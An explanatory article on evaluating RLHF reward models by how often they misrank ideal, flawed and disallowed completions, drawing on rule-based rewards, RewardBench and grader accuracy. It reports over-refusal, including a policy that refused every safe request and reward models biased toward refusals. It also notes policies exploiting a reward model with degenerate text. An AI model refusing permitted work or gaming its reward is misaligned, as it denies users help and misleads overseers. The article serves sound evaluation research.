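# Testing a reward model by how it ranks ideal, flawed and disallowed completions

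## What a reward model does and why to test it before training

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a single numerical score to a prompt and a completion (a language model's answer to that prompt). Chatbot developers use the score to train a language model, called the policy, through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. Training adjusts the policy until its completions score higher. Errors in the reward model tend to end up in the policy, so it makes sense to look for them before training starts. One inexpensive test is to take completions whose correct order is already set by written rules of behaviour and count how often the reward model gets the order wrong.

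Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which established the standard form of RLHF for chatbots. A language model first learns to imitate good example answers. People then compare several of its completions to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices. Finally, the language model trains against the reward model. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Laboratories have since added many stages, most importantly training on rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct. RLHF is now one component among several, and it mostly handles style and preferences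 that are hard to quantify, including whether a refusal is polite or was needed at all.

### From comparisons to a score

The raw material of a reward model is pairs of completions to one prompt, with a label for the better of the two. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine completions per prompt, and every pair within a ranking gave one comparison, so a single prompt yielded from 6 to 36 of them. To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and attach a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one number. Write r(p, a) for the score of completion a to prompt p. Training rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, which ties the scores to the probability that a judge prefers a to b:

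P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(p, a) − r(p, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if a scores 1 point higher than b, and to 88% if a scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula. It does this by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(p, a) − r(p, b)), where a is now the completion that the annotator chose. This loss is 0.13 when the chosen completion leads by 2 points, 0.69 when the scores are tied, and 2.13 when the other completion leads by 2 points, so large mistakes add the most to the average.

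The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to the score of every completion to a prompt would not change any of the probabilities, so a score of 3.2 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends evaluating a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs (pairs not used in training), its calibration and the behaviour that results from it, rather than reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality. The textbook also points out that the choice of pairs determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

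### From the score to a trained policy

During reinforcement learning, the policy generates completions to prompts and the reward model scores them. An optimisation algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then slightly adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring completions more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This process repeats with new completions from the updated policy, often over thousands of batches.

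Left to itself, the process can run off the rails, because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want and a policy can find text that scores well for bad reasons. Lambert lists some of the symptoms: repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in a badly wrong answer. The usual restraint is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then maximises

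average of r(p, c) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where c is a completion that the policy produces. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Here it is the average, over the policy's own completions, of the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the policy now gives to the completion, divided by the probability that the starting model gave to it. It is zero if the two models agree, and it becomes large where the policy favours text that the starting model would almost never have produced. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began, and a small β leaves it more room to chase the score. Most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026, according to Lambert.

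The penalty also makes it possible to see what a misordered pair would do. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution of this problem: in the best possible policy, the probability of each completion is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r(p, c)/β). For two completions a and b to the same prompt, it follows that training multiplies the odds of a against b by

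e^((r(p, a) − r(p, b)) / β)

Suppose β is 0.5, the two completions start out equally probable, and the better one scores 1 point higher. The factor is e², about 7.4, so the pair moves from even odds to roughly 88 against 12 in favour of the better completion. If the reward model mistakenly gives that 1-point lead to the worse completion, the odds become 88 against 12 in favour of the worse one. These figures are idealised, because real training runs only approach this end point and use only completions that the policy happens to produce. But the order of the scores still determines which completion training favours, and the gap between them determines how strongly, which is the basic reason ranking errors matter.

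### A policy for requests, a policy for answers

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) describe a way to build written rules into the reward and a test of whether the resulting reward ranks completions correctly. Their setting is a chatbot that its developer periodically retrains to match an updated specification of how it should behave.

The starting point is a helpful-only reward model. Annotators compared completions solely by how helpful they were, and the data contained no requests for unsafe content, so the model was not directly taught how to score refusals. If a user asks for a bomb recipe, its scores for a polite refusal, a moralizing lecture and the recipe itself depend on whatever carries over from ordinary conversations.

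The usual remedy is to collect human comparisons for unsafe requests as well. Mu and colleagues did this as a baseline and found it awkward. Annotators fill gaps in their instructions with their own habits. In one experiment, some of them favoured completions about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. Fixing this kind of problem, or changing the rules later, often means relabelling old data or collecting new data.

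Two documents carry the rules. The content policy is a taxonomy of requests, which defines precisely what counts as unsafe. The behaviour policy assigns a response type to each class of request. The example policies in the paper cover erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, with nine classes of request between them. Mu and colleagues offer them as a simplified illustration and not as OpenAI's actual rules, and they leave open how a company should arrive at good ones. There are three response types:

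- **Hard refusal.** The ideal completion has a brief apology and a statement of inability to comply, and nothing more. To a request for instructions for making a bomb, the policy that Mu and colleagues trained with their method replied: "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request."
- **Soft refusal.** This is for users who may be in danger themselves. If someone writes of wanting to end their life, the ideal completion acknowledges how they feel, gently encourages them to seek help, and declines to give any method.
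- **Compliance.** The policy should simply answer. One test request was for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in a baseball game, and a good completion talks about things like the runner's skill. The policy that had trained on human safety comparisons refused.

The model should comply with innocent questions that contain an alarming verb, and also with some requests close to the limit of what is allowed. Each of the four content areas has its own class of these borderline requests, such as classifying, translating or summarising a text about harmful things without producing new harmful material, or writing a story in which a character commits suicide. These classes help detect over-refusal, which means refusing safe requests and which a developer could otherwise mistake for safety.

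To get the rules into training, Mu and colleagues break them down into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a completion, for instance that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user's morals. A second language model, the grader, estimates how probable it is that each proposition is true. The rule-based reward is a weighted sum of these estimates, and training uses the total reward:

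total reward(p, c) = r(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + w₂φ₂(p, c) + … + wₙφₙ(p, c)

Here r is the score from the helpful-only reward model, each φ is a number that comes from the grader's estimates, and each w is a weight. Judgmental language in a refusal should lower the sum and a short apology should raise it. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, a less technical account of the same work, explains that r stays in the sum because the rules should be just strong enough to enforce the safety preferences, so that the reward model can still give a strong signal on things like writing style.

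Adding the two rewards can also produce the wrong ranking. Suppose the helpful-only reward model scores a working recipe 3 points higher than a polite refusal, while a rule-based reward scores the refusal 2 points higher. The rule-based reward ranks the two completions correctly, but the total reward still ranks the recipe first. We can't tell from the rules alone whether the total follows them, because it also depends on the scores of a reward model that doesn't take the rules into account.

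### The test and its appeal

Mu and colleagues propose testing the total reward on prompts that were not used to fit the weights. Each prompt has several completions whose order the rules determine: an ideal completion, which does everything the rules require for that prompt; some flawed completions, such as a judgmental refusal; and, if the request calls for refusal, a disallowed completion, which contains the forbidden content. The ideal completion's total reward is compared with that of each other completion, and the error rate is the share of comparisons in which the other completion scores higher. Running the same test on the helpful-only reward model alone shows how much the rules have added.

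The main appeal of this test is that it doesn't require training a policy. The paper's test split has 880 prompts with four completions each, so there are about 3,500 texts to score, plus the grader's yes-or-no judgments on each. A laboratory that already runs such models should be able to do this in minutes. Mu and colleagues report that refitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a standard laptop. A developer can therefore change a feature or a weight, score the same completions again and see the effect the same afternoon. Most of the effort goes into writing and labelling the completions, which can be reused for every later version of the reward as long as the rules stay the same. Lambert recommends a similar but smaller test, using a held-out set of 50 to 200 examples that developers can run while they tune a reward model's settings.

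The alternative is to train a policy with the reward model and look at what the policy does. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) call a full training run the gold standard for judging a reward model, but also "prohibitively expensive". Lambert quotes the developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, who said the final reinforcement learning for their 32-billion-parameter version took about five days, including at least one lost to instability. They later continued their best run for another 21 days on 224 graphics processors. The comparison is loose because much of the reward in that training came from checkable answers. But developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times as much computing as the last few runs, and a fault in the reward that is found only after training adds to that total. Mu and colleagues discovered after the first PPO run with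 their human-data baseline that it refused every safe request in their evaluation.

Training runs are also noisy. Mu and colleagues note that results after reinforcement learning often have high variance, and they average five checkpoints (saved states of the policy) from near the end of training. This reduces the variation within one run but not between runs, and Lambert observes that the random seed alone can have a meaningful effect on the final model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that the outcome depends on the algorithm, the policy's architecture and the amount of computing as well as on the reward. If the policy behaves badly, the cause may therefore be something other than the reward model. A ranking test on fixed completions excludes all of those other causes.

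The method dates from 2024, although OpenAI reports that rule-based rewards had been part of its safety work since the launch of GPT-4. Its underlying measure, ranking accuracy, is more common and still in use. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, describe it as the primary metric for reward models, even though they find that it often predicts the result of training poorly. New benchmarks also use it. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences, compares 24 model configurations by pairwise accuracy and two related measures, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026) uses pairwise accuracy as its main metric for legal text. Shang and colleagues say ranking accuracy is popular because nobody has access to the true reward, and accuracy needs only labels for which completion is better. Benchmarks can get those labels from human annotators.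 In the test of Mu and colleagues, the labels come from the behaviour rules, so the quality of the test is limited by how accurately the completions reflect those rules.

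## Turning behaviour rules into ranked test completions

A behaviour policy is written in prose, so a developer must turn it into completions before running the ranking test. Mu and colleagues first split the policy into propositions. They then write rules that classify combinations of propositions as ideal, flawed or disallowed for each response type, and derive the target ranking from those rules. A language model writes a completion for each place in the ranking, and they check the results and resample any that fail. They hold out some of the prompts for testing.

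### Propositions and rules

The procedure is modelled on the instructions that a laboratory would give to human annotators. Mu and colleagues outline such instructions for requests that call for a hard refusal, with a scale from 1 to 7. A short apology with a statement of inability scores 7, and each undesirable quality, such as judgmental language, lowers the score by one point. A refusal that contains disallowed content scores 1. The researchers observed that language models handle layered instructions like these less accurately than a narrow question, such as whether a text contains an apology. So they split the policy into 21 propositions and had the grader assess each one separately.

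Some of the propositions cover whether the completion gives a complete and accurate answer, answers at least part of the request, or clearly states that it can't comply. Many concern tone, such as insults, threats and moral criticism of the user. Others are used to detect odd chatbot habits, such as claiming human emotions or abruptly changing the subject to pizza.

A proposition on its own doesn't make a completion good or bad. The rules do that, and they differ by response type. Here is a selection:

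| Trait of the completion | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology | required | not used | feature only |
| Clear statement of inability to comply | required | desired | feature only |
| Nothing beyond a brief refusal | required | not used | not used |
| Apology that acknowledges the user's feelings | not used | required | feature only |
| Encouragement to seek professional help | undesired | required | feature only |
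| Complete answer to the request | unacceptable | not used | desired |
| Judgmental language | unacceptable | unacceptable | feature only |
| Reference to a policy, law or ethical code | undesired | undesired | undesired |
| Disallowed content | disallowed | disallowed | disallowed |

"Feature only" means that the trait isn't used to sort the completion into a class, although the grader's estimate of it still enters the rule-based reward. The status of most traits depends on the type of response. For example, recommending a therapist is required in a soft refusal but counts as a flaw in a hard refusal.

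The compliance column marks no trait as unacceptable, even though over-refusal is the main thing that can go wrong with a safe request. It lists a statement of inability as "feature only". A refusal still can't be ideal, because it lacks the complete answer, but only the general definition of an unacceptable completion makes it a serious fault. Anyone reusing these rules would be safer stating directly in the compliance rules that refusing a safe request is unacceptable.

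### Five classes in three tiers

Mu and colleagues sort completions into five classes, which have the same names for every response type. For ranking purposes they fall into three tiers:

| Class | Definition | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | desired behaviour, no disallowed content | ideal |
| Minimum acceptable style | desired behaviour with some imperfections of style | flawed |
| Unacceptable completion | undesired behaviour, but logical and without disallowed content | flawed |
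| Illogical completion | doesn't follow from the conversation | flawed |
| Disallowed completion | disallowed content anywhere in the text | disallowed |

The word "anywhere" matters. A completion that apologises, declines and then gives the recipe after all is disallowed, however good its first sentence was.

Some of the three middle classes are worse than others. In a side experiment, Mu and colleagues assigned the classes fixed weights by hand: 1 for ideal, 1/3 for minimum acceptable style, −1/3 for both unacceptable and illogical completions, and −1 for disallowed ones. On that scale, a polite refusal with one stray sentence scores well above a refusal that scolds the user. Grouping the two as "flawed" hides this difference, but that is acceptable in a test that only compares each completion with the ideal one.

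The grader produces probabilities, so the classes have probabilities too. For each class, Mu and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then rescale the five products so that they sum to 1. For example, if the grader gives 0.95 to the apology, 0.98 to the statement of inability and 0.90 to the absence of extra content, the product for these three required traits of a hard refusal is 0.84. If the last estimate drops to 0.30, the product falls to 0.28, so a single doubtful trait can push a completion out of the ideal class.

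The target ranking follows from the classes. For a set of four completions it might read

c₁ > c₂ = c₃ > c₄

with the ideal completion first, two flawed ones tied and the disallowed one last. Of the six possible pairs, five have a definite order. The tied pair tests nothing.

### One prompt of each type

Mu and colleagues fully specify the set of completions for a hard refusal: one perfect refusal, two bad refusals with randomly sampled faults, and one completion that contains what the user asked for. For the other response types, they state a general aim of having an ideal completion, a few different suboptimal ones and an unacceptable one for every prompt. They also apply their labels to replies from the policies they trained, and some of those replies illustrate the tiers well.

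When a prompt asks how to create a bomb, the ideal completion is a hard refusal, containing only a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A flawed completion might add that the request is reprehensible, or decline and then ask whether the user likes pizza. The disallowed completion gives instructions. Some flawed refusals are less obviously bad. The policy trained only for helpfulness replied to this prompt with an apology, an explanation that it neither could nor wanted to provide such information, a remark about its role and an offer to help with something safer. Mu and colleagues label this a bad, judgmental refusal, though many readers would find it pleasant. It also breaks the rule against saying anything more than a brief refusal.

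When a user asks how to kill themselves, the ideal completion is a soft refusal that offers sympathy and gentle encouragement, mentions mental health professionals and declines to give a method. It should avoid urgent commands, web links and specific solutions. The policy trained only for helpfulness got most of this right, but Mu and colleagues mark its completion "less good" because it gave the number of a US hotline. They give the same mark to the policy trained on human safety data because it suggested talking to someone but not to a professional. Any completion that describes a method is disallowed.

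A request for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball calls for compliance, so the ideal completion answers the question. A test set could compare that answer with a refusal, an answer that covers only part of the question, and an answer that brings up safety guidelines for no reason. This prompt has no obvious disallowed completion, since no answer to the question would be harmful.

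The reply "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is ideal for the bomb request but flawed for the other two prompts. It is cold and offers no help to the suicidal user, and there was nothing to refuse in the baseball fan's request. Because the text is the same each time, a reward model can rank it correctly for all three prompts only if its score depends on the request. A reward model that gives high scores to anything that sounds like a refusal will do well on the first prompt and badly on the third.

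### Writing completions to order

The process starts with about 6,700 conversations, each ending with a user message. Mu and colleagues selected them with the help of a moderation model, a classifier that detects requests for unsafe content or depictions of it. They deliberately included borderline and harmless requests.

For each prompt, the researchers decide which completions they want, such as a judgmental refusal, and instruct a language model to write them. The descriptions in the behaviour policy serve as the instructions, so the researchers need to write little new text. They use a helpful-only model because it must produce everything the policy mentions, including disallowed content, and a model with thorough safety training would often decline.

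Models don't always produce the kind of completion requested. For example, a model asked for a judgmental refusal may write a polite one. Mu and colleagues therefore check each candidate with the graders, the moderation model and some further quality filters, and sample again if the intended trait is missing. No human labels the completions individually. This process produces four completions for each of the 6,751 prompts, or about 27,000 in all.

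They then split the collection by prompt. By the automatic labels, it divides as follows:

| Response type | Training prompts | Test prompts | Test completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 2,855 | 375 | 1,500 |
| Hard refusal | 2,537 | 422 | 1,688 |
| Soft refusal | 479 | 83 | 332 |
| Total | 5,871 | 880 | 3,520 |

Human labellers sorted the same test prompts somewhat differently, so the counts depend on who assigns the response type. Splitting the data by prompt keeps all four completions for a prompt in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the fitted model could learn something about a prompt during training and use it in the test.

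The test split is about 13% of the prompts, and it could probably have been larger. Mu and colleagues found that about 300 prompts per category were enough to fit the weights with a low error rate, which would have left thousands for testing. More test prompts would help most with soft refusals, because there are only 83 and under the example policy they all concern self-harm, so the test doesn't cover soft refusals on any other subject.

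Two features of this process favour the reward it is supposed to test. The graders that filter the completions also supply the inputs to the rule-based reward, so the filter would tend to remove flawed completions that the graders fail to recognise as flawed, which are the kind the total reward would be likely to misrank. The policy also learns to imitate the ideal completions before reinforcement learning, so they should resemble what it writes later, while the flawed ones may not.

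### Sampled completions and human ones

A developer could instead collect completions that models produce without being asked for particular faults, and sort them afterwards. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, provides some evidence that this makes a difference. Its wrong answers to factual questions included both ordinary ones and ones from models instructed to add subtle errors. Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers were ordinary. Factual errors aren't refusals, but a refusal written to be judgmental is probably also easier to spot than one that turned out judgmental without any such instruction. If so, error rates measured on made-to-order completions are somewhat too low.

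Sampling leaves some places in the ranking empty. When Malik and colleagues collected answers to harmful requests, most recent models refused correctly, so they had too few bad examples. They had to add older and smaller models, including one with intentionally weak safety training, and use special instructions to bypass the safeguards of others, which meant that the completions were partly produced on purpose to fill the gaps.

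Mixing completions from different models can also bias the test. Malik and colleagues scored completions from eight models to 977 prompts and found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built from. If most of the refusals in a test come from one group of models and most of the harmful answers from another, a reward model could rank some pairs correctly just because it favours text from its base model. Using a single model for all four completions, as Mu and colleagues do, avoids this problem but gives less variety.

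People can also produce the completions. For their human-data baseline, Mu and colleagues used annotators who had worked with similar policies for months. For each prompt, the annotators sampled four completions from a helpful-only model, which they could steer with instructions. They rated each completion from 1 to 7 and resampled some to get a wider spread of ratings. They also supplied an ideal completion, which they either copied from an existing one or wrote themselves. Annotators can notice that an answer is bad in a way the rules don't cover, which a pipeline built from the rules can't do.

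People also leave gaps in the data. The instructions asked for diverse completions without saying how many safe prompts should include a refusal, and only a third of them ended up with one. Across the data, good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one. The reward model learned to score refusals of safe requests almost as high as helpful answers, so the first policy trained on this data refused everything. Mu and colleagues fixed the data by replacing one non-ideal completion for every safe prompt with a refusal from a hand-written list of about 50.

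The same gap would do more damage in a test set than it did in training, because it would go unnoticed. A test set with no bad refusals can't detect over-refusal, whatever the reward model does. It therefore makes sense to base tests against written rules on completions created for the purpose, and to add natural ones wherever a developer can find enough of them.

### The safety sets of RewardBench and RewardBench 2

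Public benchmarks for reward models face the same design choices but have no single company's policy to follow. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, introduced the first widely used one, RewardBench. Its safety section has 740 prompts, each with one correct and one incorrect completion, so guessing gives 50%. They come from five subsets:

- 100 requests for dangerous content and 100 for offensive content, from a collection that the Allen Institute for AI was developing at the time. The correct completion is a refusal and the incorrect one is harmful text.
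- 136 questions from Do-Not-Answer, a dataset of questions that models should refuse.
- 154 prompts from XSTest that a model should refuse.
- 250 prompts from XSTest that a model should answer although they contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

The last subset, XSTest prompts that deserve an answer, turned out to be essential. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a chat model that Lambert and colleagues used as a reward model, ranked 93% of the pairs about dangerous requests correctly, compared with 84% for Starling-RM-34B. But on the XSTest prompts that deserve an answer, Qwen scored 42% and Starling 94%. A developer who tested only dangerous requests would have picked Qwen, the model that penalises answers to harmless questions. UltraRM-13b showed the opposite pattern, scoring 18% on the dangerous requests and 95% on the safe ones.

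These pairs mostly test the choice between refusing and answering. They include nothing like the two flawed refusals of Mu and colleagues, so a reward model could score perfectly on the requests that call for refusal and still rate a courteous refusal and a lecture equally.

RewardBench 2 made the task harder. Its safety set has 450 prompts with four completions each, one correct and three incorrect, and a reward model gets credit only if the correct one scores highest. Random guessing would score 25%. Mu and colleagues also use four completions, but they count each comparison with the ideal completion separately. If only one of the three bad completions outscores the ideal one, their error rate for that prompt is one third, while RewardBench 2 gives no credit for the prompt.

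The prompts and criteria come from CoCoNot, a 2024 dataset about when language models should decline requests, which accepts partial refusals where they fit. Malik and colleagues modified its taxonomy and left out four kinds of request on which opinion is unsettled: subjective matters, requests that need a medium other than text, underspecified questions and requests that treat the model as a human. They collected completions from twelve models and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge them against a rubric for each category. The team then checked every example by hand, which is practical for 450 prompts but would be a serious undertaking for 6,751.

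In one published example, the prompt asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The correct completion declines and explains the risk of infection and scarring, and the three incorrect ones give instructions. Under the hard-refusal rules of Mu and colleagues, the same correct completion would be flawed because it continues after the refusal. Some people would say the request should be answered. A completion is ideal only relative to a particular set of rules, so a developer whose rules differ can't reuse a public benchmark's labels unchanged.

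As Malik and colleagues describe the set, every prompt pairs one correct refusal with three compliant answers. A reward model could therefore get full marks by scoring every refusal above every answer, although they say the set tests whether models correctly comply or refuse. The 21 leading models on the paper's leaderboard score between 88% and 97% on this set, which may reflect good judgment about safety or, in part, just a general bias toward refusals. The older benchmark includes 250 safe questions, which could be used to distinguish the two.

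### When the best answer is a partial one

In all of these sets, each request is either one to refuse or one to answer. OpenAI moved away from that two-way split in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a method, used for GPT-5, of judging whether what the model writes is safe, not only whether it was right to refuse.

Yuan and colleagues motivate their work with two prompts about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Both ask for the same technical figures, but one reads like an engineering exercise and the other is a little more blunt. They label the blunt version malicious and the exercise dual-use, meaning that the user's intent is unclear and an answer could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had learned when to refuse, answered the exercise in full detail and flatly refused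 the blunt version. GPT-5 declined to give figures for the exercise, but it pointed to professional standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier.

Under the new policy, a model can answer directly, give high-level guidance that stays within the safety rules, or decline with a brief reason and constructive alternatives. An answer counts as harmful if it provides "meaningful facilitation", meaning it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For example, a model may give a broad overview of how car thieves usually work, but not step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting.

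The reward follows the same idea. One reward model gives the completion a safety score s between 0 and 1, another gives it a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1, and training uses the product:

reward = h × s

Helpfulness can be indirect, so a refusal that offers good alternatives may score well. Suppose a dual-use prompt has four completions, with scores invented for illustration. Full instructions get h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal gets h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A sound general overview gets h = 0.7 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.7. The same overview with one operational detail too many gets h = 0.8 and s = 0.5, for a reward of 0.4. The ranking from best to worst is overview, overly detailed overview, bare refusal, full instructions. In the total reward that Mu and colleagues use, a large enough helpfulness score can outweigh the penalty for harmful content.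 Multiplying the two scores prevents this, because a safety score of 0 makes the reward 0 however helpful the text is.

The largest change for a ranking test is in the rank of the short refusal. Mu and colleagues rank it first for every request that calls for a hard refusal. On the four-point helpfulness scale that Yuan and colleagues use for evaluation, a hard refusal gets a 1, the lowest mark, because it provides no value. The policy is now supposed to produce the explanation and offer of alternatives that kept a refusal from being ideal in 2024. A test set built on the older rules would count these completions as errors, so a reward model that had learned the new policy perfectly would appear to fail.

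The evidence for the new policy comes from OpenAI's own trials, and includes ratings by outside reviewers who didn't see the company's rules. The reviewers compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the answers from the new method as safe, against 87% for refusal training, and found the new method's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. In OpenAI's automated grading, the new method was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for illicit help, though Yuan and colleagues think this loss consists mostly of milder failures.

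A ranked set for dual-use prompts would also be harder to write, because answering the question is no longer enough to make a completion disallowed. The disallowed completion has to give more operational detail than the ideal one, and the most informative pairs will differ by only a sentence or a number. A grader that looks for "disallowed content" then has to judge how much detail is too much, instead of only checking whether such content is present.

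The ranking also depends on how the prompt is worded. If a user says outright that they want to blow up a building, the policy calls for a courteous refusal, even when the information would otherwise be allowed. A general overview that is ideal for a neutral question therefore becomes a fault once the user declares an intent to harm. A good test set would pair both versions of the prompt with the same completions.

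## Checking that each completion is labelled correctly

The pairwise error rate counts how often a reward disagrees with the target ranking, so it means no more than the labels behind that ranking. Suppose the reward misorders a share e of the comparisons and the labels are wrong in a share q of them. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, the test will report

measured error rate = e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q

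With e at 1% and q at 2%, this comes to about 3%, and most of the apparent reward error is label error. A developer who goes through the apparent errors will find the bad labels. The problem is worse if the same mistakes affect both the labels and the reward. If a grader classifies a sneering refusal as polite, the completion can get both a wrong label and an undeserved reward, and the test then counts no error. Mu and colleagues use the same grader to check the completions and to calculate the reward, so the grader's accuracy matters a lot.

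### The Gold set

To measure this, Mu and colleagues made a small collection of 518 completions, called the Gold set: 268 for compliance, 132 for hard refusals and 118 for soft refusals. A language model wrote the completions, and the researchers decided by hand whether each proposition was true of each one. They then tuned the grader's instructions against these answers. For one proposition, they ran the grader on the Gold set, read its mistakes, reworded the instructions and repeated the process a few times.

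The grader's accuracy depends heavily on its size:

| Grader | Training computation relative to the largest | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| XSmall | about 0.001% | 43.78% |
| Small | about 0.1% | 68.05% |
| Medium | about 0.5% | 74.84% |
| Large | 100% | 93.63% |

The questions are all yes-or-no, so the smallest grader was less accurate than random guessing. Mu and colleagues used the largest grader, which is comparable in size to GPT-4, for their main results.

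The 93.63% figure is an average over easy and hard propositions. The largest grader was right about threatening language 99.60% of the time, but only 82.90% of the time about full compliance, meaning a complete and accurate answer to the request. A grader can spot a threat just by reading the text, but has to know the subject to tell whether an answer is accurate. Unfortunately, full compliance is also what makes an answer to a safe request ideal.

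The 99.60% is less impressive than it looks. On the same proposition, the smallest grader scored 2.85% and the next one up 97.61%. These scores add up to about 100%, which is what we'd expect if one grader answered yes to almost everything and the other no. In that case, only about 3% of the completions contain a threat, and a grader could score 97% by always answering no. Disallowed content shows the same pattern, with 7.36% for the smallest grader and 92.52% for the next. If about 7% of the completions contain disallowed content, the largest grader could have scored 96.87% and still missed about four in ten of those completions, if all its mistakes were misses.

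Balanced accuracy averages a grader's accuracy on true cases and its accuracy on false ones, so a grader that always answers no gets only 50%. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that see through a user's camera, uses balanced accuracy to choose a cut-off for its judge because the human labels are unevenly distributed.

Mistakes also add up across propositions. An ideal hard refusal needs a short apology, a statement of inability and nothing else, and the largest grader's accuracies on these are 90.87%, 98.29% and 88.81% respectively. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all three right for about 79% of completions. The rule-based reward uses probabilities, so a wrong judgement made with low confidence affects the reward less than this figure suggests, but a confident one has its full effect.

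These accuracies are probably a bit too high. OpenAI used the same set both to tune the grader's instructions and to calculate its accuracy, according to the public release of the data, *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024). Mu and colleagues divide the set into 351 completions for training and 167 for testing, but their margins of error for the accuracies are about right for all 518 completions and much too small for 167. This suggests that they calculated the accuracies on the whole set.

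### Disputed response types

Each prompt's response type is also a label, and an error in it matters more than an error about whether a completion contains an apology. The human labellers who sorted the prompts for the human-data baseline agreed with 85% of the automatic compliance labels, 90% of the hard-refusal labels and 96% of the soft-refusal labels. If these rates hold in the test split, human labellers would disagree with the automatic response type for about 100 of its 880 prompts.

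Where the automatic and human labels disagree, the human label is more often refusal. Across both splits, 3,230 prompts have an automatic label of compliance and 2,995 have a human one. Combined with the agreement rate, these counts imply that humans chose refusal for roughly 480 prompts automatically labelled for compliance, and compliance for only about 250 automatically labelled for refusal.

Changing the label from compliance to hard refusal can reverse the target ranking of the same two completions. For example, a user might ask for a short story in which a character explains how he breaks into houses. Under a compliance label, the story is ideal and a brief refusal is flawed. Under a hard-refusal label, the refusal is ideal, and the story is disallowed if it contains a working method.

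The test can't detect an incorrect response-type label. The rule-based reward uses different propositions for each response type, so it needs a response type before it can score anything. Mu and colleagues take that type from the automatic label, which also determines the target ranking. If the label is wrong, the reward favours the wrong completion, but this matches the target ranking and so counts as a success.

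With their largest grader, Mu and colleagues measured error rates of at most 1.52% for any response type. A dispute over 10 or 15% of the prompts may well matter more than these errors. The true error rate could be lower than 10 or 15%, because the humans will be wrong in some of these cases and a dispute between a hard and a soft refusal doesn't reverse every comparison. But the disputed prompts probably include many of the borderline requests, which a developer most needs to get right to avoid over-refusal.

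### Filtering with the grader that supplies the reward

The test is partly circular because the filter relies on the same grader as the reward, so the filter tends to remove completions that the grader misreads. An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 refusals that really are judgmental, and the grader misreads 100 of them as polite. If every misread refusal outscores the ideal completion, the error rate on the unfiltered completions is 10%.

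Suppose the filter now removes whatever looks polite to the grader, but its cut-off is slightly looser, so 5 of the 100 misread refusals get through. The test set keeps 905 refusals, 5 of them misread. If the replacements for the other 95 follow the same proportions, the measured error rate is about 0.6%, even though the grader is as bad as before. Nobody filters the policy's completions during reinforcement learning, so a policy that writes refusals like the original 1,000 will still get an undeserved reward for one in ten of them. Training will then favour whatever the misread refusals have in common, perhaps sarcasm in courteous words.

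When the grader finds a fault that isn't there, the mislabelled completion stays in the test. For example, if the grader wrongly labels a polite refusal as judgmental, the filter accepts it as a flawed completion. The reward model then gives it a lower score for the same nonexistent fault, and the test counts the comparison as correct.

Mu and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the propositions may cause "correlated errors", but they are discussing a later step, in which they use the propositions to evaluate trained policies. As precautions in that step, they use evaluation prompts that don't overlap with the training prompts, and they turn the grader's probabilities into yes-or-no labels without the fitted weights. They also cite the accuracy on the Gold set and bring in other judges, including team members who rated completions without knowing which policy had written them.

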